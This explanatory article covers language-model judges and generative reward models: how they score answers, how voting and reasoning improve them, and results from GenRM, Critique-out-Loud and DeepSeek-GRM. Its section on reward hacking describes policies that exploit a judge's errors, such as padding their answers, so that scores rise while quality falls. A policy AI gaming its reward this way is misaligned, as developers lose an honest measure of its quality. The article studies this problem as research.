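# Scaling generative reward models and language-model judges through size and inference compute

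## How language models judge answers, and how more compute can be spent on a judgment

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other language models. Developers use these judges to evaluate chatbots, to pick the best of several answers to show a user, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns to favor those that score well. Older judges output only a number. Newer ones first write a critique or a chain of reasoning, so besides making the judge larger, developers can let it reason for longer, or sample several critiques of the same answer and take a vote. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers measured how much each of these methods improves accuracy, and whether training with a more accurate judge produces a better model.

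### Why training needs a judge

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, which requires a signal of which answers are good. For some tasks a short program can supply that signal by running the model's code against unit tests or comparing its final answer with the known result. Nobody can write such a program for a letter of condolence or a summary of a contract. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that rules and clear conditions cover parts of mathematics and coding, while elsewhere the criteria are more diverse and there is often no reference answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, treat rules and learned rewards as complements, with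 rules providing a robust foundation and learned models capturing what is hard to encode by hand.

People can judge a letter of condolence, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from such judgments. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. A model learns to predict their choices and then scores answers during training, because human raters could not keep up. The model that produces those answers is called the *policy*. Human choices are noisy, though. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the accuracy ceiling on older human-preference test sets at 60 to 70%, because the raters disagree with one another.

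### Judges that output a number and judges that write

The simplest learned judge is the scalar reward model. It is a language model with a linear layer added on top of its last layer, trained to take a prompt and an answer and output one number, without writing any text.

Raters supply choices and not numbers, so the builder needs a link between the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

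P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the scores affects the prediction. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The scores have no absolute meaning, since adding five points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. Training makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), in the notation of *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Where answers are plainly right or wrong, a builder can instead train on labelled solutions, and the score then estimates the probability that a solution is correct.

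A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write and learns to judge by producing text, from which a simple procedure extracts the verdict. Liu and colleagues have their model write a critique that ends in a whole number from 1 to 10 for each answer. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) end the text by asking whether the answer is correct, and use the probability that the model assigns to the token "Yes" as the score. A prompted judge works the same way but isn't trained to judge. A developer gives an ordinary chat model instructions and the answers. Here, *judge* refers to both trained and prompted models.

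Generative judges differ in how much they write before giving a verdict. A *direct judge* (some papers say "non-reasoning" or "answer-only") gives its verdict at once, while a *reasoning judge* (or "thinking" judge) first writes a critique or a chain of reasoning. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried two prompts at opposite ends of this range. One asks the model for its preferred answer with no explanation. The other, taken from the Arena-Hard evaluation, tells the model to write its own reference answer, analyse both candidates, and then decide.

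Judges also differ in whether they score each answer separately (pointwise judging) or pick the better of two (pairwise judging). Comparing can be easier than scoring because it doesn't require a consistent standard for what a 7 means. But a pairwise judge cannot rate a lone answer, and comparing every pair among 32 answers takes 496 judgments, while pointwise scoring takes 32. Pairwise judges are also prone to position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second) in the prompt. Pointwise scoring on a scale of ten whole numbers produces many ties.

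### Three ways to spend more compute

A developer can improve a generative judge's judgments in three ways. The first is to use a larger model, which applies more knowledge and skill to each token. The second is to let the same model reason for longer, so that it can check a calculation or test a claim before it decides. The third is *voting at k*, which means sampling k judgments of the same input and combining them by adding the scores, averaging them, or counting the choices.

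The computation in all three cases grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A judge with 10 billion parameters that judges an answer eight times therefore uses about as much computation as one with 80 billion that judges it once, if each judgment is the same length. The methods add different amounts of waiting time, because votes can run in parallel but a chain of reasoning has to run in sequence. A larger judge also needs a larger training run, whereas anybody can sample an existing judge again.

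A scalar reward model maps a prompt and an answer to one number by fixed arithmetic, so running it again returns the same number and averaging repeated runs doesn't help. A language model that writes a critique draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so its critiques can differ between runs. One critique may follow the algebra while another tests the result with an example, and they may reach different verdicts. Liu and colleagues classify reward models partly by whether repeated sampling can improve them.

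Repeated votes add information only when a judge samples some reasoning before its verdict, so not every language-model judge benefits from them. A direct judge, for example, may use the probability of "Yes" straight after the question as its score. Nothing random happens before that score, so asking again returns the same probability. If the developer samples a "Yes" or a "No" instead, a hundred votes only estimate the probability that one run would have given exactly. With scalar models, a developer can get an effect similar to voting by training several and combining their scores, but this requires more training rather than more sampling.

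### What voting repairs

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers with probability 0.6 on every item, and that each judgment is an independent draw. Five votes give the right majority when three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

More votes push this toward 1, though slowly. It takes about 65 of them to reach 0.95.

Real test sets mix items that a judge usually gets right with items that it usually gets wrong. For example, a judge might be right with probability 0.9 on 60% of the items, 0.6 on another 20%, and 0.2 on the remaining 20%. The last group might contain wrong answers that are long, confident and well laid out.

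| Items | Share of the set | One vote | Five votes | Endless votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 0.90 | 0.991 | 1 |
| Close calls | 20% | 0.60 | 0.683 | 1 |
| Misleading | 20% | 0.20 | 0.058 | 0 |
| Whole set | 100% | 0.70 | 0.743 | 0.80 |

Taking five votes raises accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on the easy items and 1.7 on the close calls, but lowers it by 2.8 on the misleading ones. No number of votes raises accuracy above 0.80. Voting moves the verdict on each item toward the judge's most common answer, so it removes random error but reinforces consistent error.

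A judge that was right with probability 0.7 on every item would start from the same 0.70, but five votes would raise its accuracy to 0.837, and with more votes it would approach 1. The accuracy of a single judgment is therefore a poor predictor of how much voting will help, which depends on how the errors are spread over the items. This also suggests turning consistent errors into random ones before the vote. A pairwise judge that favors the first answer shown will do so in every vote, but changing the order between votes cancels this bias. Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers before each sample partly for this reason.

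### From judgments to better answers

The simplest use of a judge is *best-of-N*, in which the policy generates N answers and the developer keeps the one the judge rates highest. This involves no training. However, the highest-rated answer is also the one the judge is most likely to have overrated, and this problem gets worse as N grows.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and scores them all. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes outputs above the average more probable and outputs below it less probable. With four outputs scored 8, 6, 6 and 4, the adjusted rewards are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The older method, proximal policy optimization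 (PPO), needs a second model about the size of the policy to estimate the expected score; GRPO uses the group average instead. Since only differences within the group count, a judge that scores every output two points too high does no harm. But if the judge gives all four outputs a 7, the adjusted rewards are all zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no scores, only pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward in RLHF can be rewritten in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so that a developer can train on the pairs with an ordinary classification loss. With y⁺ for the preferred answer, y⁻ for the rejected one and β for a constant that sets how strongly the policy must stay near its starting version, the loss on one pair is

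−log σ( β log [policy(y⁺) / start(y⁺)] − β log [policy(y⁻) / start(y⁻)] )

Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. In the original form of DPO, the pairs come from a fixed dataset. In *online* DPO, the current policy writes two answers at each step and a judge picks one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version by Guo and colleagues that uses a prompted language model as the judge, since human labels at every step would cost too much.

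### What the benchmarks measure

Most results about judges are given as *static accuracy*, which is how often the judge agrees with the labels of a fixed test set. Five test sets recur, and they differ mainly in where their labels come from.

RewardBench, from March 2024, has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a subtle but verifiable reason for the preference, such as a bug in one of two programs. Guessing scores 50%, and reward models soon passed 90%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is deliberately harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one correct answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%, and about 70% of the prompts come from unpublished human conversations. On average, models scored about 20 points lower on it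 than on the original. One of its six domains tests ties. For example, when a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a good judge should rate "red" and "green" about equally and both above any wrong answer.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), described in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. The second contains 2,555 prompts with 32 sampled answers each, all from tasks where a program can check correctness. The second part resembles best-of-N selection, because all 32 answers come from one model and the model made its errors without being asked to. On this part, a prompted judge's accuracy also depended on its instructions. Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer 68% of the time with the Arena-Hard prompt and 59% with a prompt in the style of another evaluation, Alpaca.

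*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on 49 everyday scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. GPT-4 assigned the underlying scores, which agreed with human annotators on 75 to 78% of a sample of pairs, so a judge can lose points for agreeing with people where GPT-4 did not. In the best-of-N test, a judge gets an item right only if it ranks the winner above every loser. GPT-4o got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of the best-of-N lists.

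JudgeBench tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer, leaving out matters of taste. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradicting itself counts as an error, so a judge that flipped a coin each time would score 25%, not 50%. Many strong models from 2024, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than what Tan and colleagues call random guessing.

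A reward model's high accuracy on a fixed test set does not guarantee that it will train a good policy. Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, the score on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of answers picked by best-of-16. But when they used 17 of the models to train policies with PPO, the link nearly vanished. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, while some top scorers did badly because they derived from a different base model than the policy did. Frick and colleagues trained policies with several reward models and had people vote on the results. Among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a worse policy. Part of the explanation must be that a policy in training keeps producing answers that a fixed test set does not contain.

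### Reward hacking and the gold judge

When a policy trains against a judge, the judge's scores can keep rising while the policy's answers stop improving or get worse by any independent standard. This is called *reward hacking* or overoptimization, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Studying it requires an independent standard at many points along a training run, and collecting that many human labels is very expensive.

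Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a model instead. They took a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold judge*, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Each served as a *training judge*, the model whose scores the policy optimises. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each training judge, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold judge. The gap between the two judges' scores shows the hacking directly.

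The training judge's score kept climbing, and the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved. For best-of-N the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N, about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The gold score followed

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

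reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the training judge. In the best-of-N case the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Having fitted the curve on N up to 1,000, they predicted the result for N up to 60,000, and the prediction held.

Larger training judges gave higher gold scores, and so did more training data, although judges of every size stayed near chance below about 2,000 comparisons. Unexpectedly, a larger policy was no better at exploiting the judge. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the judge than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, having started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the training and gold judges' scores was nearly identical. This comparison covers only two policy sizes, both tiny by 2026 standards.

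If a training judge's score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimising it would waste effort on the noise, but the gold score would keep rising with the training score. Because the gold score falls instead, the training judge must make errors that the policy can find and move toward. These errors resemble the misleading items in the voting table more than the close calls.

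The weakness of the design is that the gold judge is also a model. The experiment measures how a weaker judge differs from a stronger one, so it cannot reveal flaws they share. For example, if both judges overrate long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers will appear to succeed.

Researchers still build on it, with larger models in each role. To study the effect of data, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold judge of 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The attainable gain in gold score grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows the policy. Letting the policy drift beyond the limit set by log M therefore brings no more gain and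 risks hacking. More data raises the attainable gain very slowly. By this formula, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take a trillion comparisons.

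## The first generative verifiers of 2024: reasoning before the score

In the summer of 2024, most trained judges were still scalar, including most verifiers, which judge only whether a solution is right or wrong. A scalar verifier has to catch a mistake in a single pass over the solution, without writing out the calculation again. Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained its failures in a conference talk by saying that "LLMs need tokens to think, even for verification." They published a test of that hypothesis in August 2024, and two other groups published related methods between August and October.

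### Scoring with the word "Yes"

The simplest version in *Generative Verifiers*, called GenRM, changes only the output. The verifier reads a problem x, a solution y and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" It learns by ordinary next-token prediction to continue with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones. Its score is the probability of the first word:

direct score = P("Yes" | x, y, question)

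The second version, GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought"), starts from the instruction "Let's verify step by step". It writes a rationale v that goes through the solution line by line, and only then answers the question:

reasoning score = P("Yes" | x, y, v, question)

To vote, Zhang and colleagues draw K rationales v₁, …, v_K and average:

score at K = (1/K) × Σᵢ P("Yes" | x, y, vᵢ, question)

They use K = 32 unless they state otherwise. They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities rather than counting votes. Averaging is better suited to ranking, since a count out of 32 would leave many solutions tied.

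The direct version did about as well as a scalar verifier, or slightly better, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the rationale rather than from replacing a number with a word.

### Where the rationales came from

A verifier can only learn to write rationales from examples, and human-written ones are expensive. A cheaper method is to ask a language model to check many solutions and keep the rationales that end in the right verdict. This filter still keeps many rationales whose verdicts are right only by chance, because guessing gets a yes-or-no verdict right half the time.

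Zhang and colleagues gave the model that wrote the rationales a reference solution to compare with the one being checked, which made faulty lines easier to spot. The reference could be any model-written solution that reached the known final answer, and the prompt labeled it "Expected Answer". The finished verifier is given no reference, but its rationales still contain lines headed "Expected Answer", which it fills in by working out the step itself.

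Gemini 1.0 Pro generated both the solutions and the rationales, so the method needed no stronger model. The labels can be wrong, because a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning and an automatic checker sometimes rejects a right answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore added another filter, keeping the rationales for a solution only if more than half of them agreed with the checker. Training on several rationales per solution also helped, perhaps because their mistakes differ and the verifier doesn't learn any one of them.

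They also mixed solution writing into the training data. The total loss was

loss on verifying + λ × loss on writing correct solutions

with λ = 1/4 for the grade-school problems. This improved verification on every task they tried, for the direct version as well as the reasoning one, although too large a λ hurt. It is plausible that a model which has practised solving such problems is better at filling in the "Expected Answer" lines. The benefit ran the other way too, since training on verification made the model better at producing solutions.

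Two toy tasks show what the method can do with flawless rationales, which a short program can write for both. In one, the policy sorts words alphabetically, and in the other it joins their last letters. A 2-billion-parameter verifier trained on lists of two to four words selected solutions for lists of five or six almost as well as a perfect judge would.

### The cable bill

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems. In one of them, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 a month and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. How much does he save? The solution to be checked prices the bundle at 80% of $10, which is $8, and concludes that Tim saves $42. But $10 is the price of each service, so the bundle costs $16, and Tim pays $26 in all and saves $34.

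A scalar verifier gave this wrong solution a score of 0.9999. The reasoning verifier accepted the first two lines, calculated the price of the bundle as $16, marked that line as incorrect and carried the correction through to $34. Its average score over 32 rationales was 0.0015, so no single rationale resulted in a probability above about 5% for "Yes".

The rationales do not always agree so closely. Another solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and reports 12%. The scalar verifier scored it 0.84 and the reasoning verifier 0.25, roughly what eight confident approvals out of 32 would produce. The published rationale for that problem also objects to a correct line. In a third case, the verifier rightly rejects the claim that √53 equals 9, but its reason is that √53 "is a prime number", so a correct verdict can follow from poor reasoning. Zhang and colleagues picked these examples, so the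 examples show how a rationale can catch an error but not how often this happens.

### Picking from 16 solutions

In a best-of-N test, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 16 solutions to each of about 1,300 GSM8K test problems, and a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, which reasoned before scoring, picked one. Gemini solved 73% of the problems with a single attempt and 93.4% when the verifier chose. Most of that gain came from using a trained verifier at all. A scalar verifier, built on the same base model but scoring without reasoning, reached about 91.0%, a figure that *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reads off the published chart. Reasoning before scoring added about 2.4 points to the scalar verifier's 18-point gain, which removed about a quarter of the remaining failures.

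The reasoning verifier's advantage was larger on problems harder than those in training. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers only on grade-school problems and tested them on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The share solved rose from 28% to 44.6%, and the reasoning verifier matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 result with only five solutions. On the mathematics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, its lead over the scalar verifier was 0.5 points at elementary level, 1.3 at high-school level, 3.1 at college level and 3.5 in abstract algebra. These results suggest that the lead grows with difficulty, but the last two subjects have only 100 test questions each, so those leads amount to three or four questions.

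The reasoning verifier needs fewer solutions than the scalar verifier but can require more computation. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) calculates that generating N solutions and checking each M times takes N(1 + M) long generations. With five solutions and 32 votes on each, that is 165 generations, compared with 32 generations and 32 quick passes for the scalar verifier. Later researchers asked whether plain sampling would have been a better use of the computation. The reasoning verifier's advantage in the number of solutions also shrinks when the solutions vote as well. When Zhang and colleagues chose the final answer with the highest total score across solutions, the reasoning verifier needed 2.5 times fewer solutions than the scalar one.

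Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters on GSM8K and tested them on MATH. Scalar, direct and reasoning verifiers all improved with size, and the generative ones outperformed the scalar ones at each size. The 9-billion model belongs to the newer Gemma 2 generation, so the step from 7 to 9 billion parameters also includes better pretraining. On GSM8K, voting helped at all three sizes, and two votes were enough to beat a single greedy rationale, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. With 32 votes each, the fine-tuned Gemma verifiers beat a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model, so training mattered more than general ability here.

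### Critique-out-Loud: a critique, then a number

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on preferences between chatbot answers. They kept the scalar score and the Bradley-Terry loss, but had the model write a critique of each answer before scoring it. The model is one network with two output layers. One writes the critique, and the other computes the score from the prompt, the answer and the critique.

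Ankner and colleagues began with pairs of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, marked the better answer in each pair and wrote a critique of both. They trained the reward model, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, to imitate these critiques. It then wrote its own critiques for the whole dataset, and they trained the scoring layer on those. When they instead trained the scoring layer on the large model's critiques, which were unlike the ones it would receive in use, average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.03 at 70 billion.

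Ankner and colleagues do not report accuracy on held-out pairs from their own training distribution. RewardBench is an out-of-distribution test because its pairs come from other sources. Critiques added 4.65 points there for the 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with scalar models of the same size. In chat and safety, the 8-billion model with critiques also beat the 70-billion scalar model.

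The quality of the selected answers improved less. On the 500 open-ended prompts of Arena-Hard, best-of-16 selection with critiques raised the win rate by 1.84 points for the smaller model and 0.89 for the larger. Llama-3.1-405B judged the answers, and it had also labelled the training pairs and written the first critiques, so the gain partly measures how well the reward models learned its preferences.

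Voting, which averages the scores from several critiques, helped little. With 16 critiques, it added at most 0.70 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.49 points for the 70-billion-parameter model on the reasoning section of RewardBench, and nothing on the other sections or on Arena-Hard. Within the reasoning section, accuracy kept rising with more critiques only for answers of one or two sentences. For longer answers, it declined after eight critiques.

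One published critique suggests a reason. The problem is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The correct answer is −2, but one solution gives −1. The 8-billion-parameter model's critique faults that solution for not explaining the quadratic formula, then declares −1 the only valid answer. The scoring layer still rated the solution below the correct one, so it must have detected something the critique missed. Zhang and colleagues had objected that nobody filtered these critiques for correctness. If the critiques miss the same error every time, averaging 16 of them cannot recover it. Liu and colleagues later reran Critique-out-Loud as a baseline for their own judge at DeepSeek.

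### Generative Reward Models: learning from its own reasoning

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to reason about two answers and then name the better one, without the scoring layer or the larger helper. They had it judge pairs whose preferred answer was already known and tried two ways of training it on the results.

The first method follows the earlier Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) and fine-tunes the model only on reasoning that led to the right choice. This barely changed accuracy on held-out pairs, which was 67.4%, against 67.8% for the prompted model without this training. The second method uses DPO to train on pairs in which reasoning that led to the right choice is preferred over reasoning that led to the wrong one. This worked much better, probably because the model can learn from the contrast what to avoid,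 whereas a collection of successes includes many lucky guesses.

Mahan and colleagues trained separate judges on two datasets, UltraFeedback (general instructions) and UltraInteract (mathematics, code and logic). They tested each judge on held-out pairs from its own dataset and then on RewardBench. The generative judges combined 32 votes for each verdict.

| Judge | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, held out | RewardBench reasoning section after UltraInteract |
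|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, reasons first | 67.8% | 77.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Scalar (Bradley-Terry) | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | below 50% |
| Trained, direct | 73–74% | 78.9% | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Trained with DPO, reasons first | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

On familiar data, the reasoning judge tied with the scalar model on UltraFeedback and scored about 4 points lower on UltraInteract. On unfamiliar data, it scored 3 points higher in one case and more than 16 points higher in the other, where the scalar model did worse than guessing. The scalar model had evidently learned cues that predict the label within UltraInteract but mislead outside it. On the sections of RewardBench other than reasoning, however, the reasoning judge trained on UltraInteract scored 75.0%, below the 78.0% of the prompted model it started from.

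The source of the reasoning also mattered. In another variant, Mahan and colleagues told the model the right choice in advance, asked it for a justification, and trained on the result. Over three rounds on UltraInteract, held-out accuracy rose from 85.1% to 88.6% to 90.8%, while accuracy on RewardBench fell from 68.6% to 61.4% to 58.2%. The team suspects that the justifications differ too much from what the model would write unprompted, which fits the finding of Ankner and colleagues about critiques the model did not write itself. This explanation fits *Generative Verifiers* less well, because Gemma was trained there on rationales that Gemini had written with a hint, and still transferred to harder problems. But Gemini's hint was a reference solution, which helps a model find the error, while a revealed verdict only tells it which side to argue for.

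Using 32 votes instead of one raised the DPO-trained judge's accuracy by 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench, and by 4.6 and 4.9 points in the UltraInteract experiment. After its third round on UltraInteract, the judge trained on justifications scored 58.2% on RewardBench with either one vote or 32, as one would expect from a judge whose errors are consistent.

These gains look much larger than those of Ankner and colleagues partly because the baselines differ. Mahan and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, which allows a good deal of randomness, and compared 32 votes with one such sample. Ankner and colleagues sampled at 0.5 and compared the average with a greedy critique, which has no sampling noise. Some of the gain that Mahan and colleagues measured therefore came from removing noise that their own sampling had introduced.

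### What was open at the end of 2024

At the end of 2024, there was fair evidence that a judge that reasons before scoring handles unfamiliar material better than a scalar model of the same size, and that extra votes help when it checks reasoning. The evidence was weaker for open-ended answers. *Generative Verifiers* covered only tasks with checkable answers and listed coding, alignment and open-ended generation as future work. For tasks without checkable answers, the evidence for voting was mixed. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters in two of the three papers and 70 billion in the third.

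The best-of-N tests also used fixed generators, with Gemini 1.0 Pro writing the GSM8K solutions and Llama-3-8B-Instruct writing the Arena-Hard answers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) calls this a bottleneck because a verifier trained on poor samples from one generator may overfit to them. A stronger policy makes fewer mistakes, and they are probably subtler than reading "$10 each" as $10. None of the three groups had trained a policy against its judge, and Mahan and colleagues named reward hacking as a question for later work.

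## DeepSeek-GRM: voting over principles and critiques

By the end of 2024, voting had done little to improve judges of open-ended answers. In April 2025, Liu and colleagues, at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, published a judge for general questions designed to improve with more samples. For each question, it writes its own criteria, which they call principles, and then critiques the answers against them. Two samples can therefore differ in their criteria as well as their reasoning. The main version, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, has 27 billion parameters and is based on Google's Gemma 2.

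### What one judgment contains

The prompt supplies the question, all the candidate answers and four fixed criteria: instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. The judge adds criteria suited to the question, with a percentage weight for each, then analyses the answers and gives each an overall score, a whole number from 1 to 10. The judge writes this score directly, and no separate step computes it from the weights.

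In one published case, a student asks for a behavioral neuroscience exam review that uses analogies and metaphors. The judge wrote four weighted criteria: depth of the analogies (30%), coverage of the core material (30%), clarity (20%) and engagement (20%). It rated both answers as thorough but the second one's analogies as more creative, and scored the answers 8 and 9, in agreement with the label. A scalar model of the same size scored the first answer higher.

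The judge scores pointwise but reads all the answers together, so one judgment can cover a whole list. On RMB's best-of-N lists, scoring the list at once instead of pair by pair changed accuracy by at most half a point.

### Why the judge has to learn to write principles

Liu and colleagues found in a pilot that asking a model for principles is not enough. They had GPT-4o write principles and score the answers four times per item, and kept the principles that led to the right choice. They then tested GPT-4o and the untrained Gemma model with no principles, with self-written principles and with the filtered ones. The test items came from the hard chat section of RewardBench and from IFEval, the part of PPE that checks whether an answer follows precise instructions.

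| Judge and principles | Hard chat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, self-written | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B, none | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B, self-written | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B, filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Principles that GPT-4o wrote itself did not improve its score, while filtered ones added about 1.5 points. Gemma gained more on hard chat, even from its own principles. Because the filter used the correct labels, the filtered results show how much good principles can help, but not how well a judge could do alone. Liu and colleagues trained the judge to write principles as part of its output.

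### The two training stages

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT), begins with filtered fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V2.5, a model with 236 billion parameters, wrote three judgments of each item in a collection of preference data. Liu and colleagues kept a judgment only if it scored the best answer strictly above every other, and they dropped an item as too easy if all three judgments were right. The model almost never succeeded on some items, so they also sampled judgments with the correct choice revealed in the prompt. When the prompt revealed the correct choice, the model sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. This may partly explain why revealed verdicts had transferred so badly for Mahan and colleagues.

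Gemma then trained on 186,000 of these judgments mixed with 1.07 million general instruction examples. Leaving out the general examples lowered average accuracy more (from 68.8% to 63.3%) than leaving out the judgments did (to 66.1%).

The next stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 237,000 items. The judge writes four judgments of each item. A judgment receives +1 if it gives the best answer the strictly highest score and −1 otherwise, so a tie for first place receives −1. If three of the four are right, the group average is 0.5, and the adjusted rewards are +0.58 for each right judgment and −1.73 for the wrong one. The reward depends only on the scores, so a judgment that ranks the best answer first for a bad reason receives the same +1 as one with sound reasoning.

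Liu and colleagues penalized drift from the starting model instead of rewarding correct formatting. They kept the penalty strong because, with a weaker one, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of item, such as RMB's harmlessness pairs. The two stages took about 35 hours in total on 128 A100 GPUs.

Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 68.8% to 69.9% with greedy decoding. It also raised the accuracy of a model trained only on general instructions, without the filtered judgments, from 66.1% to 68.7%. Judgments lengthened most on reasoning items and became slightly shorter on safety items, although the reward had no length term.

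### Adding up the scores

To vote, the judge samples k judgments of the same answers, in shuffled order, and the developer adds up the scores. If S(i, j) is the score that judgment j gives to answer i, then

final score of answer i = S(i, 1) + S(i, 2) + … + S(i, k)

In one published example of voting, the model judges two programs for the same exercise three times. The programs must compute a sequence in which each odd-numbered term is the sum of the two terms before it and the one after it, and each even-numbered term n is 1 + n/2. The first program mistakenly adds an extra n to every odd-numbered term n from the third on, and the second program is correct. In the first judgment, the model wrongly reports the same kind of mistake in both programs and scores them 8 and 8. In the next two, it identifies the difference and scores them 5 and 9, then 7 and 10. The totals are 20 and 27, so the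 correct program wins even though the first judgment didn't separate the two.

Summing also breaks many of the ties that Malik and colleagues observed in ratings from 1 to 10, since a sum over 32 judgments can range from 32 to 320. Dividing the sum by 32 approximates the average of all the scores the judge might give, which carries more information than its most probable score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the average was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

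### A second model to discard weak judgments

Simply adding the scores gives careless and careful judgments equal weight, so Liu and colleagues trained a meta reward model, a scalar model also built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. It reads the question, the answers and one complete judgment, and estimates whether that judgment ranked the best answer first. Its training data included both right and wrong judgments, some of them from DeepSeek-GRM itself. At test time it rates all k judgments, and only the scores from the higher-rated half are added. In the programming example, it rated the useless judgment at −15.8 and the other two at 1.3 and 1.7.

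The best number of judgments to keep depends on the task. Out of 32, keeping 16 gave the best average, 72.8%, compared with 71.5% for keeping only the top one. But the single top judgment did best on PPE's checkable tasks, with 65.2% against 63.2% for the sum of 16. It did much worse on RMB's everyday scenarios, with 65.2% against 70.3%. This makes sense if one sound check can settle whether an answer is correct, while judging general helpfulness benefits from several points of view.

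### How much the votes added

The averages below cover RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB. All the judges start from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and sampling used a temperature of 0.5.

| Judge | Greedy | 1 sample | 8 votes | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9% | 67.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM with meta model | – | – | 72.0% | 72.8% |
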